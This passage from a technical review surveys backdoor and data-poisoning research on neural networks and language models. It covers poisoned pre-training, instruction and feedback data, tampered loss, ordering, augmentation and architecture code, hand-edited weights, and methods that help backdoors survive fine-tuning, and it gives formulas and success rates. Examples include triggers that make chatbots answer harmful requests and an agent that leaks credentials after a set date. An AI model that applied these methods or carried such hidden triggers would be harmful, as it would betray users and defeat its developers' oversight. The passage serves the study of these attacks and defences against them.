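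The researchers varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. At every share, the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far. Separately, they resumed training from three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. Four fully poisoned batches, about 4,100 samples, were enough for a high success rate from each point, although the last version had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

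The distribution of poisoned samples across batches mattered somewhat. Training processes examples in batches, here of 1,024, and adjusts the weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps, or weight adjustments, on poisoned data. If half of a batch is poisoned, 512 samples contribute to a single step. If a tenth of each batch is poisoned, about the same number of samples contributes to five steps, and each step starts from weights that the previous one has already moved towards the backdoor. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, poisoned documents have the most effect per document when they are scattered randomly through a huge corpus, which can happen without the attacker arranging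 it.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. After the success rate had reached nearly 100%, Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps without poison. The rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain the differences from only three cases. Because 1,700 steps is about 1% of Pythia's full training run, a backdoor learned early from a single burst of poison would have to survive far more clean training. In the 72-model experiment, by contrast, poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training.

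### Poisoned instructions

Users, volunteers and contractors supply some of the instructions and example answers that developers use for fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can submit 50 to 500 examples to such a collection but can't see the victim model's weights. The attacker wants the model to classify any text that mentions a chosen name, such as James Bond, as positive.

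Wan and colleagues trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten data sets of about 500 examples each and put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the sets. In the more powerful version of the attack, the poisoned examples were strongly negative sentences about James Bond with the label "positive". Like Turner and colleagues' hard-to-recognise birds, these examples exploit the fact that training changes the weights most where the model is most wrong. Wan and colleagues then tested the models on thirteen tasks that did not appear in the training data, including the detection of insults and hate speech. The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts about James Bond on average, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. As few as 100 poisoned examples, or about 2% of the training data, were enough to cause consistent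 errors. With 100 poisoned examples, the error rate of the 3-billion-parameter model was more than double that of the smallest model.

Wan and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data, but Souly and colleagues did. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. They summarised the results in a fitted formula, where β is the number of poisoned samples and n the size of the data set:

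- attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The success rate stays the same as long as 0.86^β · log n stays the same. If n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, log n grows by a factor of 5/3, and the attacker needs log(5/3) ÷ log(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4 more samples to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact number of extra samples deserves little weight.

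They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The German-language backdoor exceeded 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Making GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests took more samples than it had with Llama. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, by a factor of 16 raised the number of samples needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings, but hardly on the amount of clean data.

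The Llama experiment may also understate the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data a hundredfold, but this data consisted of harmless instructions. They always used equal numbers of harmful requests with refusals and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, so the poisoned share of harmful requests stayed at 50%. Adding thousands of extra refusals might change the result, although refusals without the trigger would not contradict the backdoor either.

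### Poisoned human feedback

Developers often use preference data to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the human judgements. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr attacked this stage in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. According to Souly and colleagues, the attacker poisons the reward model's training data so that a trigger phrase makes the chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

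*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* uses a similar set-up and swaps the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appears in the prompt. The attacker therefore needs to control both the prompts and the judgements, as a hired annotator might. The poison also affects the chatbot less directly than a bad example answer does, since the reward model has to learn the association before the chatbot can learn it from the reward model.

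The same paper shows that the preceding stage requires little poisoned data. Its instruction data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

### Where the percentage still matters

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of whether a backdoor planted in fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the data. The attacker in their experiment publishes a model and so controls all of its fine-tuning, but the results also show how a data set's composition affects a backdoor. The model is an agent that leaks the user's credentials once the system date reaches a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters,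 and counted a backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time.

No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples met that standard, even where 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common only at about 1,000 examples. Near the boundary between failure and success, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Success showed no steady trend with the percentage of data poisoned.

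The percentage of poisoned examples did affect whether the behaviour stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. With too few clean examples to train the model to behave normally without the trigger, the attack became easy to notice.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a case where the percentage of poisoned data determined whether the attack succeeded. They planted a general bias in favour of a chosen subject, with no trigger. A data set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, and both were 40% poisoned.

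These results are compatible if the poison's effect depends on whether clean data competes with it. A rare trigger appears only in poisoned samples, so clean data can't weaken what the model learns about it. A bias without a trigger has to show on ordinary prompts, and every clean example trains the model to answer such prompts without the bias. Nobody has tested this explanation across all of these settings. If it is right, the finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned samples applies to backdoors in particular, not to data poisoning in general.

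### Survival through later training

Souly and colleagues measured their pre-training backdoors before the models had gone through the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. An attacker who poisons web text needs the backdoor to survive all of that fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tested this only on a small scale, using models with a backdoor that made them switch to German. Training Pythia on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%.

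In 2026, Hu and colleagues pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents in three stages: example answers, preference data on safety, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate for a single attempt was 50.9% after the third stage. With a rare string as the trigger, the final rates were 10.5% for 32 attempts and 1.8% for a single attempt.

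The experiments disagree about whether later training removes a backdoor:

| Target behaviour | Where the attacker planted it | Later clean training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Pre-training | Example answers, then preference data | Survived, at up to 100% |
| Harmful answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Pre-training | The same | Did not survive |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Resumed pre-training of Pythia | English answers to German questions | Almost 0% |
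| Harmful answers (*Sequential Data Poisoning*) | Refusal examples in the instruction data | Preference data on harmlessness | Switched off |
| Attacker's command, ordinary trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Pre-training | Example answers, preference data, reinforcement learning | Survived, at 92.7% in 32 attempts |

In all five rows, the backdoor disappeared when the later training dealt with the target behaviour itself and survived when the training was about something else. Safety data pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on clean examples of exactly when not to answer in German. Chatbot data would not normally include examples that discourage gibberish after a strange string, and safety preference data contains little about which command to run for a file path. Five results can't establish a rule, especially since the models, training methods and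 amounts of poison differed, but the pattern suggests that a developer can't rely on routine safety training to remove a behaviour that nobody thought to train against.

### More harmful behaviours and larger models

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice at once. Anthropic acknowledges that the near-constant number of poisoned documents might not hold for more harmful behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code. Hu and colleagues' runs with fewer poisoned documents are the closest test so far. With 250 documents, in five runs across the three model sizes, the final agents never produced the attacker's command. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced it for 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the text, about 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed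 for gibberish.

The command is more complicated than gibberish and also had to persist through later training, so this comparison combines two difficulties. Testing the models right after pre-training doesn't separate these difficulties, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test.

Hu and colleagues' results also leave open whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for the command. They trained three models, using more text for the larger ones, and put 50,000 poisoned documents into each training set. With the rare-string trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The rates should have been similar if only the number mattered, and highest for the smallest model if only the percentage did. However, each figure comes from a single run, and in the main experiments the largest model's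 rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% between seeds.

Studies also disagree on whether larger models are easier to poison. At 0.1% poison, Hu and colleagues' attack with the ordinary trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time in the smallest model, and 51.9% and 92.7% of the time in the larger ones. Wan and colleagues also found larger models easier to poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a bias without a trigger, planted through text in public discussions. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

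None of these pre-training experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. Repeating the work at that scale would cost as much as training a frontier model, so direct evidence may have to come from the companies that train them. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle has always been getting poisoned text into the training data, rather than the number of documents required, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer.

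## Experiments with control of the training run or its code

An attacker who trains a network for a customer can poison the data after the customer hands it over, so the poisoned samples don't have to pass inspection. The attacker can also leave the data alone and change the loss function, the order of the examples, the network's architecture or the final weights. Someone who only writes code for the training can do some of this too.

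### BadNets

In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the hired trainer has to keep the architecture that the customer ordered. A trainer who could choose the architecture could easily build a backdoor by adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. With the architecture fixed, the trainer has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training data.

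Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which an honestly trained network was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies and changed their labels. Sometimes they had to adjust the learning settings before the training worked, which a hired trainer can do but a supplier of data can't.

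They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the false label. In a harder version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one, so that a 3 was labelled a 4. This worked on over 99% of triggered images, and the network made slightly fewer errors on clean images than one trained without the backdoor. The attack succeeded even when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. That share is far larger than the 0.01% in Chen and colleagues' face recognition experiments, but a trainer whose data nobody checks has little reason to keep it small.

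The second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, grouped into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
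| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, so a customer who checked accuracy for each kind of sign, rather than only the average, might have rejected it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though this result comes from a single photograph.

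#### From US signs to Swedish signs

In the last experiment, a user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five categories. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which detect visual features such as edges and shapes, and retrains the other three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
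|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor carried over but was much weaker. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the clean network's by 2.5 points. The attacker also could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave, because the user had replaced the layers that assign the labels.

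To strengthen the backdoor, Gu and colleagues looked for neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger. They multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a fixed factor before releasing the US network. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 25 points below that of the honest network. This appears to be the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract, which would mean that the figure describes the strengthened attack, not the plain one. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, but a user who had not adapted an honest network to the same signs would have no baseline for noticing the drop.

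The user in this test left the layers that detect the trigger unchanged, which made it easier for the backdoor to survive. Kurita and colleagues later trained backdoors to survive fine-tuning of the whole network.

### Altered loss code

Training a network reduces its loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from those given in the training data. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studied an attacker who changes only the code that computes the loss, for example in an open-source library. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the resulting model.

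Whenever the victim's training program computes the loss for a batch of clean examples, the altered code also makes copies of them with the trigger and the target label. It computes a second loss for the copies and returns a weighted sum of the two:

- ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor

The attacker can't adjust the coefficients by trial and error, so the code has to set them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. Then it chooses coefficients that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise

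- ‖ α₀ · ∇ℓ_main + α₁ · ∇ℓ_backdoor ‖²

An adjustment of the weights based on this combination reduces both losses at once, as long as any small adjustment can do so.

On ImageNet, a network trained from scratch with the altered code had an accuracy of 65.3%, the same as without the attack, and 99% on the backdoor task. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an existing network, a single pixel worked equally well as the trigger, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

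Because the code can compute any label, the target behaviour can be more complicated than one fixed answer. A network that read two-digit numbers added the digits when the input contained one trigger and multiplied them when it contained another, with about 95% accuracy in both cases. Another network counted the faces in a photograph, but with the trigger it identified four particular people, with 62% accuracy. In a third test, a language model labelled as positive 98% of the film reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood. The trigger is his name, so anyone who writes about him sets off this backdoor.

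Choosing the coefficients automatically mattered less than the description of the method suggests. In the test with two-digit numbers, fixed, equal coefficients still gave 94% and 93% on the two backdoor tasks. An attacker who can't check the result would still value a method that doesn't require guessing good coefficients.

### Malicious data order

Developers normally feed examples to the network in random order. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors by controlling that order, without changing any images or labels.

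Their attack exploits the fact that training adjusts the weights according to the average gradient of a batch, and very different batches can have similar averages. The attacker first prepares a batch X̂ of triggered images with the target label, but never gives it to the network. Instead, the attacker searches the real training set for a batch X that would change the weights in nearly the same way:

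- choose X from the real data to minimise ‖ ∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X) ‖²

Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches and searched them for the closest match. An attacker who can't see the victim's network trains a substitute on the same batches and uses the substitute's gradients.

The results depended heavily on the trigger. With a flag-like pattern across the whole image, an attacker who knew the CIFAR-10 network achieved a success rate of 91% with batches of 32 images and 69% with batches of 128. Without knowledge of the network, the rate was between 49% and 68%. With a trigger of nine white lines, the rate was 22% to 34% with knowledge of the network and 16% to 18% without it. Chance alone would give about 10%, and poisoned data gave over 99% in the same tests. The paper's claim that reordering works almost as well as altering data therefore holds only for the flag-like trigger with batches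 of 32. Even then, the rate varied widely between target labels, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

"Reordering" is also a slightly inaccurate name for the backdoor attack, which can use some images repeatedly and leave others out. A developer who recorded the contents of every batch could notice the repetitions and omissions.

### Altered augmentation code

Data augmentation gives a network more varied training images, for example by randomly flipping and cropping them. Developers often take the code for this from open-source projects without reading it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) shows that such code can plant a backdoor while the stored data set remains clean.

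The paper describes three attacks. The first uses simple image transformations, the second uses a generative model to produce altered images, and the third combines several augmentations. The second keeps the correct labels, but its images may look different from normally augmented ones. The third makes no visibly malicious change and, according to the paper, outperforms Shumailov and colleagues' data-order attack. It also needs access to only one function in the training program, and developers expect that function to change their images.

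### Weights edited by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors in trained networks without further training. Their attacker can see and change all the weights but needs only a few sample images, not the training data.

The method relies on neurons that contribute little to the network's normal answers:

1. The attacker switches off neurons one at a time and notes which ones the network can do without.
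2. Among these, the attacker selects the neurons that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger, and increases the weights leading into them until the two kinds of response hardly overlap. In convolutional layers, the attacker can replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern.
3. The attacker adds a constant to each selected neuron so that it stays inactive on clean images. Fine-tuning on clean images then barely changes the weights leading into it, because an inactive neuron passes back no gradient.
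4. Finally, the attacker strengthens the connections from these neurons to the target label.

In the combinations of network and trigger that worked, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy usually fell by no more than about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a 100% success rate with 50 sample images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable result. The editing took from a few minutes to an hour. For CIFAR-10 and a face recognition network, Hong and colleagues also had to adjust the trigger to the network, so the attacker could not use whatever object was convenient.

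Experiments have given different results on whether these backdoors survive fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for five passes over clean images from the same task, and the success rate stayed between 88% and 100%. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a handcrafted backdoor in a network for German traffic signs disappeared after one pass over Belgian signs. The change of data may explain the difference, because the protection in the third step works only while the selected neurons stay inactive, and unfamiliar images could activate them. Whatever the reason, an attacker can't rely on handcrafting alone if the user adapts the network to a new task.

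### Backdoors in the architecture

Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the backdoor into the network's architecture, so that it would survive even if the user threw away all the weights. Developers often copy the code for an architecture and train the network on their own data, and an attacker could publish a tampered version of that code.

The tampered network has an extra connection that carries the original image directly to a late layer. A few fixed calculations along this connection detect a small black-and-white checkerboard. With pixel values between −1 for black and 1 for white, and with α, β and δ as constants chosen by the attacker, the detector computes

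- A = avgpool( e^(β·image) − δ )^α × avgpool( e^(−β·image) − δ )^α

Here "avgpool" averages over a three-by-three square of pixels. The first factor is large where there are white pixels and the second where there are black ones, so their product is large only where both occur close together. The network adds A to the values in the late layer. A is almost zero for most images, but the checkerboard makes it large enough to outweigh everything the network has computed about the image. The detector contains no trainable weights, so training can't remove it.

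The detector must not fire on clean images. An earlier version reacted to white patches, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that if a detector fires too often during training, training can adjust the other weights to cancel it out.

One experiment compared an architectural backdoor, BadNets and a handcrafted backdoor on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained 50 networks for each attack and kept the one with the strongest backdoor. A checkerboard trigger reduced accuracy from about 80% to 10%, which is chance level, for both the architectural backdoor and BadNets, and from 77.0% to 19.6% for the handcrafted backdoor. The researchers then reset all the weights and retrained the networks on a data set of faces. This removed the BadNets and handcrafted backdoors, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance.

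This backdoor persists, but it gives the attacker less control. Because the attacker doesn't know what weights the user's training will produce, they can use the backdoor to cause errors but can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. In Chen and colleagues' example, the backdoor could make the door system fail, but it couldn't make the system admit the intruder as the manager.

Many services process requests from several users in one batch. Later architectural backdoors can leak or change the results of other users in the same batch, according to a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*.

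### Inspection, retraining and code review

None of the three obvious precautions a user can take works against all six attacks. In the table, retraining means training again from random weights on clean data. The entries follow from how each attack works, and the papers tested only some of them.

| Attack | Inspecting the data | Retraining from scratch | Reviewing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Works only if the trainer shows the poisoned set | Removes it | Finds nothing, because the training program is normal |
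| Altered loss code | Finds nothing | Plants it again if the same code is still in use | Can find it |
| Malicious data order | Finds nothing | Plants it again if the attacker still controls the order | Can find it, if the review covers the right component |
| Altered augmentation code | Finds nothing in the stored data | Plants it again if the same code is still in use | Can find it |
| Weights edited by hand | Finds nothing | Removes it | Finds nothing |
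| Architecture | Finds nothing | Doesn't remove it if the user keeps the architecture | Can find it |

Retraining removes a backdoor that exists only in the weights, but it defeats the purpose of hiring a trainer or downloading a finished network. For the three attacks that tamper with the training process, the developer needs clean code as well as clean data. But a developer will run the same code again unless they suspect it.

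Code review is therefore the main defence against four of the six attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov agree that it can expose their altered loss code, but they found that the automated tests in three popular libraries checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. They propose comparing the steps of the loss computation in every round of training with a signed, trusted list, because the second loss requires extra steps. This defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the malicious code for the data-order attack could be in the operating system, the disk or the storage software, so a reviewer might have to look far beyond the training program.

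An architectural backdoor needs a path from the input to a late layer, and a reviewer can look for one. But Childress and colleagues cite a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed such an added structure. They also describe ImpNet, an attack that inserts the backdoor when a compiler translates the network into machine code, so a review of the original source would find nothing wrong.

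Hong and colleagues compare a network from an untrusted trainer to a compiled program from an untrusted supplier, in which no automatic tool can find every hidden function. They suggest that trainers instead supply a cryptographic proof that they followed the customer's instructions, although in 2021 they considered this too difficult to do efficiently.

### Access as an assumption

Here too, the researchers granted themselves the attacker's access. The risk to a particular developer depends on three quantities:

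- chance of a successful attack = chance of access × chance that nobody notices the tampering × attack success rate

The experiments mainly measure the last hurdle. If an outsider had one chance in a thousand of getting altered loss code into a library, the overall chance of success would be below 0.1% even with a 99% success rate at that last hurdle. An engineer who already has permission to change the library would face only the second and third hurdles.

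Some papers argue that attackers could realistically gain access to the training run or its code, but their evidence is indirect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov refer to attacks that inserted malicious code into ordinary software. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that slightly different versions of well-known architectures circulate in open-source projects, though they believe these differences are harmless. These examples show a possible route for an attack, but not how often anyone has used it to plant a backdoor. When training is outsourced, the trainer has full access from the start, so the customer has to judge whether the trainer is honest.

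## Experiments with poisoned pre-trained models

An attacker who supplies a pre-trained model has to plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning that the attacker can't see. The BadNets backdoor partly survived retraining for Swedish traffic signs, but the user retrained only the last few layers. People who adapt language models often fine-tune every layer, so Kurita and colleagues looked for a backdoor that would still work after full fine-tuning.

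The attacker needs weights θ that contain a working backdoor after fine-tuning. Let FT(θ) be the weights the user ends up with, and L_P the poisoning loss, which is small when the model gives triggered inputs the target label. The attacker then has to

- choose θ to minimise L_P( FT(θ) )

and must also make sure that the fine-tuned model does the user's task about as well as a clean one. This is hard because one optimisation sits inside another. To judge a candidate θ exactly, the attacker would have to fine-tune the model from start to finish, change θ slightly and do it all again.

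A simpler method, which Kurita and colleagues used as their baseline, is to train the model on poisoned samples and publish it without accounting for the user's later fine-tuning. The extra training can damage what the model learned in pre-training, and the user may become suspicious if the model performs worse. Fine-tuning can also overwrite the backdoor, because networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new.

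### A penalty on conflicting gradients

Fine-tuning reduces the user's own loss, L_FT. Each step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of that loss, from θ to θ − η · ∇L_FT(θ), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, its effect on the poisoning loss is approximately

- L_P(θ − η · ∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The expression in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If it is positive, the user's step also reduces the poisoning loss and so strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor.

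For example, a network might have only two weights, with a poisoning gradient of (1, −2) and a fine-tuning gradient of (2, 2). The inner product of the gradients is 1 × 2 + (−2) × 2 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of the user's fine-tuning changes both weights by −0.2. The change in the first weight lowers the poisoning loss by about 0.2, but the change in the second raises it by about 0.4, so the loss rises by about 0.2 overall.

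Kurita and colleagues' method, RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), adds a penalty for such conflicts. The attacker minimises

- L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 2λ. It is zero whenever the inner product is zero or positive, so the attacker's training favours weights from which the user's first step would not damage the backdoor.

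The formula covers only that first step, while real fine-tuning takes many. It also requires the gradient of the user's loss, which the attacker can calculate only with the user's data. Without that data, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from a proxy data set for a similar task.

### Embedding surgery

A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Fine-tuning mostly changes the embeddings of words that occur in the fine-tuning data. A rare trigger word hardly ever occurs there, so it keeps almost the same embedding the attacker gave it.

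Kurita and colleagues exploit this in three steps:

1. The attacker trains a simple classifier that looks only at which words a text contains, and picks the ten words most strongly associated with the target label. For positive film reviews, these should be words like "great" and "amazing". An attacker with only proxy data gives preference to common words, because they are more likely to mean the same thing in the user's texts.
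2. The attacker fine-tunes a clean copy of the model and averages the ten words' embeddings: v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10.
3. The attacker gives this average embedding to every trigger word and then runs RIPPLe.

As a result, the model reads a meaningless trigger much as it would read strong praise, even before the poisoning starts.

### Results for sentiment, toxicity and spam

Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT, a language model from Google, and then fine-tuned the whole model on clean data, as a user would. The three tasks were to judge film reviews, detect offensive posts and filter spam, and the attacker wanted the labels "positive", "not toxic" and "not spam", respectively. The triggers were five rare letter combinations, such as "cf". The researchers inserted more triggers into longer texts, with one in each film review sentence, three in each post and 30 in each email. The emails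 averaged 328 words.

Each cell in the table shows the label flip rate, followed in brackets by performance on clean texts. Performance is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other two tasks. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each class, then averages the scores over the classes. The clean models scored 92.9, 80.2 and 99.0 on the three tasks.

| Task and attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
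|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's data (SST-2) | 100% (91.5) | 100% (93.1) | 100% (92.3) |
| Sentiment, IMDb film reviews | 14.5% (83.1) | 99.8% (92.7) | 100% (92.2) |
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | 100% (90.8) | 100% (92.4) | 100% (92.3) |
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | 100% (91.4) | 100% (92.2) | 100% (92.4) |
| Toxicity, user's data | 99.2% (78.3) | 100% (79.3) | 100% (79.3) |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 74.2% (81.2) | 80.4% (79.4) | 96.7% (80.7) |
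| Toxicity, Twitter posts | 79.5% (77.3) | 87.1% (79.7) | 100% (80.9) |
| Spam, user's data | 97.1% (41.0) | 0.4% (98.8) | 57.8% (98.8) |
| Spam, Lingspam emails | 97.3% (41.0) | 24.5% (68.1) | 60.5% (68.8) |

The penalty made the biggest difference when the attacker had only the IMDb reviews. Plain poisoning then flipped 14.5% of negative reviews and lowered accuracy by almost ten points, while RIPPLe flipped 99.8% with almost no loss of accuracy. With either of the other two sentiment proxies, Yelp or Amazon reviews, plain poisoning also flipped 100%, although accuracy was slightly lower than with RIPPLe.

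The attack worked poorly on spam. Plain poisoning had a label flip rate of 97%, but the filter performed so badly on clean emails that no user would have kept it. With the user's data, RIPPLe alone flipped no more emails than a clean model did. Adding embedding surgery raised the rate to 57.8% without harming the filter. With proxy data, the rate was similar, but performance on clean emails fell by 30 points. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains so many obvious signs, such as repeated promises of quick money, that the triggers can't outweigh them.

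They also tried the names of five technology companies as triggers for positive sentiment. With the user's data, this gave a label flip rate of 100% and an accuracy of 92%.

### The effect of the user's settings

Kurita and colleagues also changed the user's fine-tuning settings one at a time for the sentiment task. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the label flip rate from 100% to 65.0%, even though the attacker had the user's data. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 lowered it only to 99.7%.

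They then combined the higher learning rate with the smaller batches. The table shows label flip rates for the sentiment task under these settings, where a clean model scored 6.3%.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Surgery only | Plain poisoning with surgery | RIPPLe with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.5% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
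| Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 32.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 32.7% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

The full method kept a flip rate of 50% to 63%. The penalty alone was less reliable, and did worse than plain poisoning on the Yelp and Amazon reviews. On the Amazon reviews, plain poisoning plus embedding surgery did about as well as the full method. The penalty may help less here because it protects the backdoor against one small step, and a higher learning rate makes every step larger.

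The toxicity backdoor was more robust under the same harsher settings. The full method flipped the labels of 100% of toxic posts when the attacker had the user's data, and 81.7% or 91.3%, depending on the proxy dataset, when the attacker used a proxy.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.00002 to 0.00005 as the normal range of learning rates for BERT. A user could therefore weaken the sentiment backdoor considerably just by choosing a rate at the upper end. Kurita and colleagues suggest using a rate close to the point where training becomes unstable. However, the harsher settings also lowered the clean model's accuracy by two points. Using the higher rate during poisoning did not help the attacker.

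### Poison in the early layers

Li and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning removes these backdoors. Earlier methods calculated the poisoning loss from the output of the network's last layer, so they mainly changed the later layers. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers most, because the early ones handle general features of language that are useful for almost any task. A user who fine-tuned the model was therefore likely to overwrite the backdoor.

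Their attack adds up the losses over all layers. It applies the same small classifier to the output of each layer i and minimises

- Σᵢ [ poisoning loss at layer i + ordinary loss at layer i ]

so that even the first layers have to react to the trigger. When Li and colleagues examined the model after fine-tuning, the early layers still reacted strongly and only the top few had lost part of the backdoor.

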